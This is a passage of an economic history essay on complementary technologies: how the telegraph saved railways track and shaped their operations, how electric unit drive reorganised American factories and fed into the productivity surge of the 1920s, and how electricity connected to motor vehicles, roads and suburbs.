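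Running trains more slowly would have made accidents less deadly, but it would have tied up more locomotives, cars and crews for the same traffic. Optical telegraphs were another possibility. Claude Chappe's French network used movable arms on towers, which operators read through telescopes, and in good weather a detailed message could get from Paris to Marseilles in about ninety minutes. Field points out that fog disrupted such systems and that they never worked successfully at night, though train crews most need to know what is ahead in fog and darkness.

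Partial double-tracking is the most realistic alternative. If each mile cost the same, doubling 13% of the system would have cost as much as Western Union's entire book value. Doubling a quarter of it would have cost $239 million, or $12 million a year at 5%. The $957 million is therefore best read as an upper limit on what the telegraph saved in track. A second track would also have removed the risk of head-on collisions and left room for growth. For both reasons, the true saving was probably well below $48 million a year. These figures do not measure what the railways contributed to growth.

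### What the railways gave the telegraph

A telegraph company needed a long, clear strip of land and access to every pole on it. Railways offered both, and their trains could deliver poles and wire along the route. After the Civil War, Western Union realised that building along railways was much cheaper than building along public roads. Its contracts gave railways free telegraph service, and in exchange the railways barred all other telegraph companies from their land, as a historian explains in The Civil War Monitor's *Episode 6*.

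Railways also supplied staff. At most small stations, according to RailsWest, the railway's telegrapher also handled Western Union's messages and earned a commission on them. A village that sent a few telegrams a day could hardly have supported a telegraph office by itself, but it could have one if the railway was already paying the operator.

Railways mattered much less as customers of the telegraph at first. Du Boff (1980), in *Business Demand and the Development of the Telegraph in the United States*, attributes the telegraph's rapid growth before 1860 to merchants and other businesses. Of fifty telegraphed items he counted in newspaper columns from 1847 and 1848, thirty-eight concerned commodity prices, shipping or other market conditions.

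The exclusive contracts strengthened Western Union's monopoly as well as its partnership with the railways. Field reports that the company's critics complained about barriers to new telegraph companies, including long-term contracts with railways. A federal law, reproduced on OpenJurist, later required certain railway and telegraph companies that had received public grants to operate their telegraph lines through their own employees, and allowed other telegraph companies to connect to those lines.

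### Reluctant railway managers

In *Iron Horses Versus Lightning Wires*, Schwantes found that railway managers resisted using the telegraph to run trains until decades after the Civil War, even at progressive companies such as the Erie and the Pennsylvania. He disputes the business historian Alfred Chandler's claim that "the railroad and the telegraph marched across the continent in unison".

Before the war, railway managers had understandable reasons for making little use of the telegraph. Schwantes's *Disinterest and Distrust* describes how several railways let telegraph companies build on their land but used the wires only for occasional business messages. Timetables and time intervals seemed safe and efficient enough, and the telegraph seemed expensive and unreliable. In a review of Schwantes's later book, Russell (2020) adds that badly built poles rotted, fell on the track and wrecked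 trains. Managers also could not be sure that a telegraph company's operator would put an urgent train message ahead of a paying customer's.

In 1853 the engineer Laurence Turnbull, cited by Du Boff, blamed American railways' poor safety record largely on their reluctance to use the telegraph. More passengers had died on the railways of New York State in 1852 than on all British railways, and the overall American accident rate was ten times higher. Differences in track, fencing or speed could explain part of that gap, so the comparison doesn't isolate the telegraph's effect.

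The Civil War pushed the railway and telegraph industries together, but managers still disagreed about using the telegraph to direct trains. Schwantes, in *At War With Time and Space*, contrasts two officers who ran railways for the Union army. D. C. McCallum, formerly of the Erie, used the telegraph to supervise trains and change their movements. Herman Haupt scoffed at this and ran his trains by strict timetables. McCallum's methods prevailed, and a younger generation of managers took them into civilian railways.

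The railways' difficulties with the telegraph continued after they had accepted it. Managers disliked handing authority over trains to another company's telegraphers, so after the 1870s they hired their own. According to Russell, they paid these telegraphers so badly that many left for telegraph companies as soon as they had some experience. In 1907 Congress limited the hours that dispatchers and operators could work. To comply, railways would have had to double their skilled telegraph staff, according to Schwantes's *Regulating the Telegraph*, and the major companies moved much of their dispatching to the telephone instead. *The Train and the Telegraph* (Schwantes, 2019) concludes, according to its publisher's summary, that war, safety regulation and financial need drew the two industries together, rather than any belief that they belonged together.

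Chandler and Schwantes are partly describing different things. Telegraph wires spread beside railway tracks, but that doesn't prove that anyone used them to direct trains. Schwantes has the better evidence on the use of the telegraph in running trains. Even the spread of the two networks was hard to study until recently, because data were lacking on when each place gained access to them. A mapping project at the Neubauer Collegium set out to fill that gap.

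His account is still consistent with large gains by the 1890s. Anderson, whose company appears in Schwantes's research as an example of resistance, called the telegraph "a necessary railroad fixture" in 1891, though he added that its possibilities were still underdeveloped. Growing traffic probably contributed as much as persuasion to this change in attitude. A late train holds up few others on a line with four trains a day but can hold up dozens on a busy one, so the telegraph became more valuable to a railway as its traffic grew. The $957 million estimate is for that later period and would greatly overstate the telegraph's savings in 1855.

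### Chilled beef

The long-distance trade in fresh meat depended on the railway, the telegraph and the refrigerated railway car. Until the 1870s, beef for eastern American cities travelled as live cattle. The refrigerated car, which Nonnenmacher dates to 1874, allowed companies to slaughter the animals in giant stockyards in Chicago, Kansas City, St. Louis and Omaha and ship only the meat. This cost half as much as shipping live cattle. Concentrating the slaughter in a few places also produced enough waste to be worth processing into glue, fertiliser, brushes and false teeth.

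The telegraph let a packing company match shipments to customers by learning what each city needed before loading the rail cars. This mattered for fresh beef because a carload soon loses its value if it arrives where nobody wants it, while a live steer can wait a few days for a buyer at the cost of its feed.

The United States had a large railway network and a national telegraph company by 1866, but Field dates the nationwide marketing of perishable goods to the 1880s, when the refrigerator car was also available. This trade depended on all three technologies, so it grew nationwide only after the last of them arrived. The refrigerator car was harder to replace than the telegraph. Meat would have spoiled on a long summer journey in an ordinary car, however well informed the packer was, whereas a packer without a telegraph could have sent regular quantities on orders arranged by post and accepted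 more waste. Nonnenmacher calls the telegraph "required" for the exact control of shipments, which is a narrower claim than saying the trade could not have existed without it.

### Price news and ships

Merchants, unlike railway managers, took to the telegraph at once. In 1846, according to Nonnenmacher, a change in New York's wheat and corn prices took four days to reach Buffalo. A telegraph line joined the two markets in 1848, and from then on prices moved together. In a 1992 article, Field calls the contribution of this change to growth unclear and regards the savings from logistical control (the close direction of trains, stocks and shipments) as better established.

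He compares news by telegraph with news by train. By 1860 a letter could travel from New York to Chicago in two days, so without the telegraph prices would still have adjusted, but days later. This kind of train dispatching, however, was impossible without the telegraph, because a warning sent by train can't overtake the train it concerns.

Private profit is also a poor guide to what faster price news was worth to society. Suppose a Buffalo merchant hears before anyone else that wheat has risen in New York, and buys from a farmer who hasn't heard. The merchant gains roughly what the farmer loses, and the country has no more wheat than before. Yet many people will pay for such an advantage, and pay more to stay ahead of each other. Earlier news can also benefit society, by helping merchants send grain sooner to places that are short of it or by making shares easier to sell. The size of those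 benefits is hard to establish.

Field (1998), in *The Telegraphic Transmission of Financial Asset Prices and Orders to Trade*, applied this reasoning to the stock market. The telegraph lowered the cost of trading each share, but trading grew so much that exchanges, brokers and short-term traders used more labour and capital over time. Field judged it unlikely that the return to society from this use of the telegraph came close to the return from logistical control. These costs and benefits are hard to measure, and his judgement would be weaker if active trading made it much cheaper for companies to raise money.

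Field's doubts about the telegraph's small advantage over the railway carry less weight for price news sent across the ocean, where no train could do the job almost as well. Before the first lasting transatlantic cable of 1866, a price or an order could cross only as fast as a ship. The early cable carried two words a minute, though by 1870 an improved receiver had raised this to twenty. Even at the slower rate, a short message about cotton could arrive the same day instead of more than a week later, early enough for the merchant to change what he shipped.

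Steamships could also gain from the telegraph, as railways did. An owner could cable a port to tell a captain where the next cargo was waiting, which saved the ship from lying idle or sailing empty in search of one. But no wire could reach a ship at sea, so the owner could redirect it only when it called at a port, whereas a dispatcher could redirect a train at its next telegraph station.

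## Electric motors and the redesign of the factory

A factory owner who wanted the larger gains from electric motors had to move the machines and often put up a new building, whereas a railway could put up telegraph wires without moving its track. American manufacturers took about forty years, from the 1880s to the 1920s, to learn this and make the changes.

### Line shafts and belts

In most steam-powered factories, one engine drove all the machines. The engine turned line shafts, metal rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and more belts ran from the countershafts down to the machines. To start a machine, its operator pulled a lever that engaged a clutch or shifted the belt from a loose pulley to a driving one (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

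Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the order of the work, so a part might cross the floor several times before it was finished. Belts carried power between floors through holes in the ceilings, which could also let fire spread. The overhead shafting blocked the light, dripped oil, kept greasy dust in the air and left no room for cranes in most of the building.

All the shafting turned whenever the engine ran, even if only a few machines were working. Estimates from the time suggest that turning the shafting took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and belts, and workers had to fill and adjust thousands of oilers every day. A broken line shaft stopped every machine in a room, and a broken engine could stop the whole factory.

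### One motor turning the old shafts

Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. The simplest way to use one was to replace the steam engine with it. In 1895, a professor visiting the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found motors in the basement near the engines they had replaced. One motor drove 1,200 looms through the mill's shafts and belts, using current from a hydroelectric plant upriver.

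The Ponemah mill gained cheap power from a distant source. Small workshops could also save money, because small steam engines wasted fuel. Steam was still cheaper in the early 1890s for large factories without cheap hydroelectricity. Outside the engine room, the factory stayed the same, with its shafts, belts, friction, dirt and rows of machines. Few factories still worked this way by the end of the First World War, according to Devine, though a shoe factory in Maine did until 1962.

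### A motor for each group of machines

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding proposed dividing a factory's machines into groups, each with a short line shaft and its own motor. Engineers called this group drive. An early example was General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, where 43 motors turned 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor.

Under group drive, a factory could shut down one department while the others worked, and a broken shaft stopped only one group of machines. Coal savings were typically 20 to 25%. Many owners also paid less for fire insurance because they no longer needed belt holes in floors and walls. Departments could also face in any direction. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power by belts from one central shaft.

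Within each group, however, machines still stood along a shaft, belts slipped, and oil dripped from above. The coal saving was also small, because fuel for power usually made up 0.5% to 3% of production costs. Using a quarter less of it reduced total costs by 0.75% at most.

Some buyers had other reasons for choosing group drive. In 1893, the owners of a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, accepted General Electric's group-drive proposal, although it was the most expensive bid. The plan put seventeen motors on the ceiling, where they took up no floor space. The mill would also be cleaner, and the motors would not throw sparks into air full of cotton lint.

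### A motor on every machine

Unit drive gave each machine its own electric motor and eliminated the shafting. It needed far more motor capacity than group drive, often five to seven times as much for the same machines, because each motor had to meet its own machine's peak load. Machines in a group rarely all ran at full power at once, so their shared motor could be sized for their average load plus a margin.

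Removing the shafts and belts reduced energy, maintenance and building costs, often by more than the extra motors cost. But these savings were small relative to total production costs. Devine estimates that driving the machinery, including energy, equipment and upkeep, accounted for less than 10% of production costs, and probably about 5%.

The gains in output were much larger. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. A 25% rise would reduce the cost of labour and equipment per unit by a fifth. The manufacturers chose to describe their results to engineers, so the reports probably leave out many disappointing cases. Still, gains of this size explain why the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed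 electric drive even if it had used several times as much power.

Much of the extra output came from changes in layout. Because electric power came by wire, engineers could arrange machines in the order of the work and shorten the distance materials travelled. Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites a 1934 estimate that handling materials accounted for more than a fifth of the average factory's wage bill. Overhead cranes could now reach any part of the floor, and workers could bring portable power tools to a heavy casting instead of moving the casting. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses in the same building.

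Factory buildings could also be lighter and cheaper, because their walls and roofs no longer had to support heavy shafting. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, connect unit drive with single-storey factories, where materials could move in a line from one end to the other. A company could enlarge such a plant, or rewire one department, without stopping the rest.

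Motors also gave operators better control of speed. A belt slipped under a heavy load, which slowed the machine and could spoil the work. Most shafts had only two or three pulleys, so operators often had to run a machine below the best speed for the job, and might have to leave their work to change speeds. An individual motor ran more steadily, and the operator could adjust its speed electrically where the work required it.

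### The productivity record

Steam engines provided about 80% of the capacity for driving American factory machinery around 1900, before electric motors replaced them. Devine compares this change with the economist John Kendrick's figures for manufacturing productivity.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
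| 1909 | Just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour grew by an average of 1.3% a year from 1889 to 1919 and 3.1% a year from 1919 to 1953. Growth was unusually fast in the 1920s, at about 5.6% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that decade, total output rose by 64%, with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital, so nearly all of the increase counts as growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

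The table also shows that electric motors alone did not produce the surge. Their share rose by about 28 percentage points between 1909 and 1919 and by 25 points in the following decade, but output per hour rose by 12% in the first decade and 72% in the second. Output per unit of capital fell until 1919 and then rose by half over the next ten years.

Devine's explanation is that unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War. Nobody collected national statistics on how factories distributed power, so his dating relies on indirect evidence. For example, engineers were still recommending group drive for many purposes in 1926. Power capacity per unit of capital hardly changed between 1889 and 1909, dipped by 1919 and then rose by 36% in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were fitting motors to individual machines.

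### The partners of unit drive

Factories first needed a cheap supply of electricity. Alternating current, which utilities increasingly supplied after 1895, made it economical to send power over long distances, so one large central station could serve many customers. Steam turbines made large stations cheaper to build and run, but only if demand was high enough to keep them in steady use. Utilities therefore merged small networks and looked for factory customers, whose daytime use complemented the evening demand for lighting.

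In 1909, 64% of the motor capacity in factories ran on electricity that the factories generated themselves, but by 1919, 57% ran on purchased electricity. David and Wright report that the price of purchased power fell substantially in real terms, starting in about 1914–1917. They attribute the fall partly to politics, since utilities largely escaped town regulation and could build regional networks under state regulation.

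Manufacturers also needed suitable motors. Direct-current motors could easily run at different speeds, but they cost more, needed more attention and gave off sparks. The alternating-current induction motor, on sale from 1892, was smaller, simpler and cheaper, but changing its speed seriously impaired its performance. This mattered less as factories bought specialised machine tools that worked within a narrow range of speeds. Devine could not determine whether cheap induction motors caused this specialisation or resulted from it.

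The machines had to change too, because their makers had designed them for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their products for unit drive, but one engineer thought this was not enough and called for "a complete re-design of present machine tools". A 1928 textbook described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

The gains from unit drive also depended on skilled engineering to plan the new factory, and many small manufacturers had no electrical engineers. From 1905 the Detroit Edison Company took on some of its customers' co-invention in order to sell them electricity. It lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering and installation free of charge.

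### Why owners kept their old factories

In the economic historian Paul David's account, the late arrival of cheap power only partly explains the delay. Many manufacturers already had steam- or water-powered plants that still worked well, and replacing them early was unprofitable. Owners often added motors to their existing equipment, which limited what the motors could do. Favorable conditions for investment in the 1920s then allowed firms to build new plants around unit drive.

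Waiting to switch to electricity could make sense for a factory owner. Suppose an old steam factory makes a roll of cloth for $8 in wages, materials and fuel. A new electric factory could make it for $7, but its building and equipment would add $2 per roll, for a total of $9. The owner of the steam factory should keep it, since the money spent on it is gone either way. A newcomer has to pay for a factory in any case. If the building and equipment for a new steam factory also cost $2 per roll, the newcomer would pay $10 per roll with steam and $9 with electricity.

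Damron's records of cotton mills in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 fit this reasoning. New mills adopted electricity earlier than established ones, and after 1915 the great majority started with it. Of the 136 mills that opened after 1919, 19 did not use electricity. Three of these had moved into existing factories, and five were in towns with no other electrified mill. Among established mills, those using steam were more likely to switch than those using water power, which cost very little to run once the dam and wheel were built.

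An older industry could therefore fall behind a newer one. In 1929, North Carolina's cotton mills got 77% of their power from purchased electricity, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was much older.

Adding motors to old plants could also have reduced output per unit of capital, since a firm would own more equipment while producing about as much as before. But this can explain only part of the decline up to 1919, because more than half of it had occurred by 1899, when electric motors still provided less than 5% of capacity.

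### Tests with factory and county data

National figures combine the effects of electrification with those of everything else that changed in the 1920s. Damron's data cover 714 mills, many of them over several years. He compared changes in productivity at mills that adopted electricity with changes over the same years at mills that did not. This method removes the effects of lasting differences between mills, such as location, and of changes that affected all mills in a given year.

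Electrification raised labour productivity by about 10% and total factor productivity (TFP) by about 9%, though the 95% range for the TFP gain is wide, at roughly 1% to 17%. The method also can't rule out that some mills hired a better manager at about the time they electrified.

Damron then looked for the source of the gain. Electrified mills had about 12% more horsepower and 7% more spindles per worker, but these differences explain little of the gain because TFP already allows for both. He found no clear increase in night shifts or in the quality of the cloth. He concluded that the mills had probably rearranged their machines, but the records don't describe layouts, so he inferred this by eliminating other explanations.

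His comparison of partly and fully electrified mills supports the inference. Labour productivity was about 11% higher in mills that ran entirely on electricity than in mills without it, but only about 1% higher in mills that combined it with steam or water, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because it compares different mills, and the fully electric ones may have been newer or better run.

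Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, challenge the view that electricity took decades to raise productivity. They studied industries in large urban US counties from 1890 to 1940. Industries that already used a lot of power in 1890, such as flour milling, had the most to gain from cheap electricity, and counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant were the most likely to have it. The researchers measured the productivity gap between these industries and others, then compared how it changed in counties near hydropower and in counties further away.

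The researchers compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power use with one at the 25th. By 1900, being near a hydroelectric plant had raised labour productivity in the more power-intensive industry by 4% relative to the other. This advantage grew to about 11% by 1920 and lasted until 1940. When the researchers ignored location and compared only industries, they found no clear gain until 1930, as earlier studies had. They concluded that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable electricity, rather than the difficulty of reorganising production.

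The early date is the least certain part of this result. Electric motors provided less than 5% of national capacity in 1899, so a 4% gain by 1900 is surprisingly large, even for places with cheap power. The main measure also uses the locations of hydroelectric plants in 1912. Using plants that existed in 1900 instead made the results much noisier, though they still showed gains by 1920.

The study gives good reason to doubt that reorganisation had to be slow, but not to doubt that it mattered. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, power-intensive industries near hydropower had more capital per worker, a smaller share of medium-skilled workers and a wider range of occupations. Fiszbein and colleagues see these changes as a possible source of the gains. Reorganisation seems to have followed quickly once cheap power was available, but Damron's evidence suggests that existing plants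 still delayed electrification. Cheap power and a suitable factory were both partners of the electric motor, and places differed in which they lacked.

Neither study can account for the whole productivity surge of the 1920s. If another quarter of manufacturing had adopted electricity in that decade and become 10% more productive, average productivity would have risen by only 2.5%. Damron's data record whether a mill used electricity but not how, so they would not show any later gain from replacing group drive with unit drive. Fiszbein and colleagues measure differences between industries and places, which cannot be added up to a national total.

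### Other explanations of the 1920s surge

Part of the surge was an accounting effect. When a factory bought electricity instead of generating it, the generating equipment and its operators moved from manufacturing to the utility industry. This raised manufacturing's measured output per hour and per unit of capital even if nothing else changed. But David and Wright still find a sharp acceleration when they count purchased energy as an input, so this was not the main cause.

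Labour also became more expensive. More than a million immigrants a year had arrived in the United States in the decade before 1914, mostly from Europe. The First World War interrupted this flow, and legislation in the early 1920s ended it. After 1920 real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright argue that employers responded by raising their hiring standards and trying to keep workers longer.

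Higher wages alone would lead firms to use more machinery per worker, which would raise output per hour but tend to lower output per unit of capital. In the 1920s both measures rose, and they tended to grow faster in the same industries. Capital per hour of work increased by only 13% over the decade. If capital has a weight of 30%, as in the bakery example, that increase accounts for about 4% growth in output per hour, compared with the actual 72%.

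David and Wright therefore combine the two explanations, treating electrification and the new approach to employment as complements with largely separate origins. An electrified plant with a fast, continuous flow of materials was vulnerable to mistakes, which made reliable, experienced workers more valuable. Individual motors also gave those workers more control over their machines. TFP growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, and a surge that broad fits general causes like these.

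Britain's real wages also jumped between 1913 and 1924, and its factories electrified rapidly between the wars. TFP growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, well below the American rate of more than 5% in the 1920s. Higher wages and electric motors were evidently not enough to match the American surge. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience of high wages, and that American high schools supplied workers who could learn new routines easily. But Britain also had weak export markets and an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so the comparison cannot isolate the effects of management or schooling.

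In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, Devine relates Alfred Chandler's argument that management improved as large companies run by salaried managers came to coordinate the flow of goods from raw material to customer. This coordination let them use their plants more intensively and hold smaller inventories. The Ford Motor Company, for example, cut its inventories by more than $200 million in five years. Kendrick's measure of capital includes inventories, so such a reduction raises output per unit of capital even without new motors.

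Better management is a plausible cause of part of the surge, but Chandler's large companies had been developing since the late nineteenth century, so their rise does not by itself explain the abrupt change after 1919. The effect of management is also hard to separate from that of electrification, because managers could coordinate production more closely once factories arranged machines in the order of the work. Damron cites growth-accounting studies that credit electrification with between a quarter and a half of manufacturing's TFP growth from 1919 to 1929, which leaves at least half to other causes.

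## Electricity and the motor vehicle

Electric motors and cars both spread rapidly through the United States in the 1920s, but this doesn't prove that they were complements, because rising incomes could have driven both. Electric motors probably did complement cars in the factories that built them, but on city streets electric vehicles and petrol cars competed for the same passengers.

### Assembly at Highland Park

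The Ford Motor Company introduced the Model T in 1908. At first, workers built each car at one spot on the floor and spent much of their time walking to get parts. In January 1910 Ford opened a factory at Highland Park, Detroit, with electric light and power throughout. Ford's engineers began using moving assembly lines there in 1913. A line carried each unfinished product past a row of workers, who stayed in place and each did one or two small jobs.

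In *My Life and Work* (1922), Henry Ford gave the labour time needed to assemble three products.

| Product | Old method | First trial of a line | Improved line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magneto (supplies current for the spark) | About 20 min | 13 min 10 s | 5 min |
| Engine | 9 h 54 min | Not given | 5 h 56 min |
| Chassis | 12 h 28 min | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 33 min |

The last figure covers only the chassis, which was all the line assembled in 1914, though people often quote it as the time it took to build a whole car. Workers added the body afterwards, and the engine reached the line complete, after almost six hours of assembly work.

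Electric drive explains little of the fall in the time needed to assemble a chassis. In the first trial, a rope and windlass pulled the chassis along a 250-foot path while six workers walked beside it, picking up parts from piles on the way. That alone achieved about 60% of the eventual saving. Engineers then raised the line to waist height and divided the work more finely. By early 1914 a chain was moving the chassis, according to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. The chain needed power, but a steam engine could have supplied it through shafts. The historian David Nye points out in *What Was the Assembly Line?* that slaughterhouses were moving carcasses past stationary workers before the Civil War.

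Electricity did more for the making of parts. An assembly line needs identical parts because it stops if workers have to file them to fit, and Nye argues that such parts were hard to make without the steady speed of electric drive. Electric drive also allowed a freer layout, which helped cut an engine block's journey through the factory from 4,000 feet to 334. Electric cranes moved heavy loads, and The Henry Ford's *Monorail Conveyor in Ford Motor Company Highland Park Plant Machine Shop, 1914* describes electric cars that carried parts along more than a mile and a half of overhead track.

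Output per worker at Ford almost doubled in 1911, two years before the first assembly line. Nye credits the new plant, with its finer division of labour, interchangeable parts, single-purpose machines and better layout. Electric drive accounted for only part of the increase. If electric drive gave Ford a gain of 25%, in line with manufacturers' reports of 1901, other changes must have raised output per worker by a further 60% to double it.

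Ford evidently started mass production before every machine in the plant had its own motor (unit drive). The Henry Ford's January 1915 photograph *Crankshafts in Machine Shop at the Ford Motor Company Highland Park Plant* shows rows of grinding machines still powered by belts from overhead shafts, though electric motors may have turned those shafts, as in group drive. The photograph casts doubt on Nye's further claim that every machine needed its own motor before Ford could arrange them efficiently.

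The eleven hours of labour saved in assembling each chassis were worth only about $3 to Ford, at the usual wage of about $2.50 for a nine-hour day. By contrast, Nye reports that the cost of materials and bought-in parts fell from $590 per car in 1909 to $262 in 1916, as Ford made more parts itself and did so more cheaply. Wages stayed at about $64 to $70 per car in most years, so Ford had not simply moved the cost onto its own payroll. Faster assembly was still valuable because demand continually exceeded supply. Ford's output rose from 35,000 cars in 1910–11 to 248,000 in 1913–14.

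Company records and engineers' reports document the assembly times and the uses of electricity but don't isolate the effect of electric drive. According to The Henry Ford's *Highland Park Plant Engine-Generator, 1915-1916*, mass production of the Model T would not have been practical without electricity. This is plausible for a plant of that size, though it is a judgement rather than a measurement.

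### Spark and starter

Cars also carried their own electrical equipment. In a petrol engine, an electric spark ignites the mixture of fuel and air. The Model T's magneto made the current for the spark with magnets on the spinning flywheel, so the car needed no outside supply. Cars benefited from electrical knowledge long before most homes had electricity.

Until the 1910s drivers started petrol engines by turning a crank, which took strength and could break an arm if the engine kicked back. In 1912 Cadillac introduced an electric starter developed by the engineer Charles Kettering. A battery powered a small motor that turned the engine over, and the running engine recharged the battery.

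The electric starter clearly made petrol cars more useful, but its effect on sales is less certain. It made driving practical for people who could not manage a crank, and it removed one advantage of electric cars, which had never needed cranking. However, Ford was already selling hundreds of thousands of hand-cranked cars before it added an electric starter to the Model T, so the starter enlarged a mass market that already existed.

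### Trucks and factory sites

Electric drive made low, wide factories practical. These factories needed a lot of land, which was cheapest away from city centres. But in the nineteenth century, a factory far from the harbour or railway station had to move its goods by horse and wagon, which was slow and unreliable in bad weather.

Moses and Williamson (1967), in *The Location of Economic Activity in Cities*, studied trucks and the location of firms in Chicago. According to *Urban Spatial Structure* (Anas, Arnott and Small, 1998), Moses and Williamson estimated that a truck's running costs and travel time were less than half those of a horse and wagon. Chicago had 800 registered trucks in 1910 and 23,000 in 1920. Firms that moved in 1908 settled an average of 0.92 miles from the city's core, compared with 1.5 miles for those that moved in 1920. A circle with a radius of 1.5 miles contains 2.7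 times as much land as one with a radius of 0.92 miles.

These figures measure the advantage of trucks and the distance firms moved, but the evidence linking the two is partly that they happened at the same time. The telephone was replacing messengers in the same years, which also made it easier to run a business away from the centre. If trucks and electric drive were complements, electrified factories should have gained more from trucks and moved further out than steam-powered ones. The figures don't separate electrified factories from others, so this part of the argument is inferred from the land that single-storey buildings needed.

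An assembly line could also work in a tall building. The extension Ford completed at Highland Park in 1914 had six storeys, and workers made parts on the upper floors and sent them down to the main line on the ground floor. Even with trucks, many factories outside the centre still depended on central harbours and rail terminals in the middle of the century, according to Anas and colleagues. Manufacturing moved to the outermost suburbs mainly after the Second World War, when trucking between cities became cheaper.

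Firms also had to learn how to use trucks. Invention & Technology's *The Dawn Of The Truck* explains that simply replacing a wagon with a truck could raise costs. A truck cost more to buy, so its owner had to find work that used its speed, capacity and stamina. A truck that waited outside every customer's door gained little from being faster than a horse. Several New York dairies found trucks inferior to horses for home deliveries.

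### Suburbs, refrigerators and credit

Electric streetcars had already allowed the middle classes to move out of the city centre, but the new suburbs clustered along the streetcar lines. Cars made it practical to live in the areas between those lines, which gave builders land for new houses. Builders could wire these houses for electricity during construction more cheaply than they could wire old ones, and the wiring allowed families to use electric appliances.

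This connection between cars and wired houses is inferred mainly from timing, and for many families the timing doesn't fit well. In the early 1930s, most American households still had no electricity or a substandard supply, according to the economic historians Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. More than 23 million cars were already registered by then, so many families must have had a car before they had a good electricity supply.

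The car and the refrigerator are more directly connected, as complements in food shopping. A family with only a car can carry home a week's meat and milk, but some of it may spoil, while a family with only a refrigerator can store the food but needs several trips to carry it home. With both, one weekly trip is enough, and a large shop with a car park can serve customers from a wide area.

This argument relies on what the two machines do, not on measurements of how families shopped. Iceboxes and home deliveries could do some of the same work, and rising incomes would have led families to buy both machines anyway. A proper test would compare the shopping of similar families with neither machine, one, or both.

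Consumer credit also complemented both cars and refrigerators. Nye calculates that a new Model T cost a Ford worker 380 days' wages in 1910 and 80 days' wages in 1921. Even at the lower price, a worker who saved a tenth of his pay would have needed 800 working days, or more than two and a half years, to buy one. Buying on instalments let him drive during those years. General Motors set up a finance company for car buyers in 1919, and shops sold appliances on similar terms. But a family still paying for a car had less to spend on a refrigerator, so the two could also compete for the same household's money.

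### Roads and the 1930s

Good roads and motor vehicles each made the other more valuable. Horse-drawn delivery wagons remained common in small towns and rural areas well into the 1920s, but The Henry Ford's *1919 General Motors Truck Company Advertisement* explains that the wagons could not compete once roads had improved. In the advertisement, the company promised that one truck and one driver would replace sixteen horses, four wagons and four drivers.

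In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, Field (2003) argues that roads failed to keep up with car sales in the 1920s and largely caught up in the 1930s. The stock of streets and highways grew by 4.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, although private investment had collapsed. Its value rose from 6.5% to 10.7% of private fixed capital. Trucking expanded on the new highways, helped by pneumatic tyres. Trucks were more flexible than trains in both their routes and the size of their loads, according to a Hoover Institution article on Field's work.

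Field connects these changes with unusually fast productivity growth. Using Kendrick's data for the private economy outside farming, he calculates that total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 2.0% a year from 1919 to 1929, 2.3% from 1929 to 1941 and 1.3% from 1941 to 1948. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) attributes the growth in the 1930s mainly to the last stage of factory electrification, more industrial research, and public infrastructure such as highways.

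Whether growth in the 1930s ranks above growth in the 1920s depends on which years are compared. Kendrick ended his comparison in 1937 and found growth of 1.6% a year, slower than in the 1920s. Field objects that much of the economy was idle in 1937, when 14.3% of the labour force was unemployed, compared with 3.2% in 1929. He prefers to end in 1941, which is a fairer comparison, although unemployment was still 9.9%.

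The economist Robert Gordon has also revised his dating of the fastest growth. His later figures put TFP growth slightly higher in 1950–1964 (1.13% a year) than in 1928–1950 (1.05%). The change comes mainly from his assumption that firms kept old buildings and machines in use longer during the Depression and the war, and so had more capital than the usual statistics show. Field replies that worn-out equipment also does less work. Gordon's two rates are so close that a modest correction for this would reverse their order.

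Even if Field's dating is right, it doesn't establish how much roads contributed. Private capital hardly grew between 1929 and 1941, and including roads would raise the growth of total capital over those twelve years from about zero to 4%. If capital has a weight of 30%, as in the bakery example, this would explain only 0.1 percentage points of the 2.3% annual TFP growth. Roads could have been a major cause only if they were worth much more to their users than an equal amount of ordinary capital.

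Field believes that they were, because each new road makes the rest of the network more useful. He also credits the better street plans that a federal housing agency helped develop for new housing. As evidence, he points out that the value of the services people got from housing began to surge in 1940, after the road network had grown rapidly. But he acknowledges that a fall in the number of empty homes may explain part of the surge. The growth of the road network is well measured, but its effect on productivity is inferred largely from timing.

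### Streetcars and electric cars

Cars took passengers from electric streetcars even though fares had fallen in real terms. Anas and colleagues note that public transport fares hardly changed in money terms from 1900 until about the Second World War, while other prices rose. Passengers switched because cars were faster, more private and more convenient, and because cities built and improved roads for them. The car and the streetcar were substitutes for commuters, but electric power in factories may have made those cars cheap.

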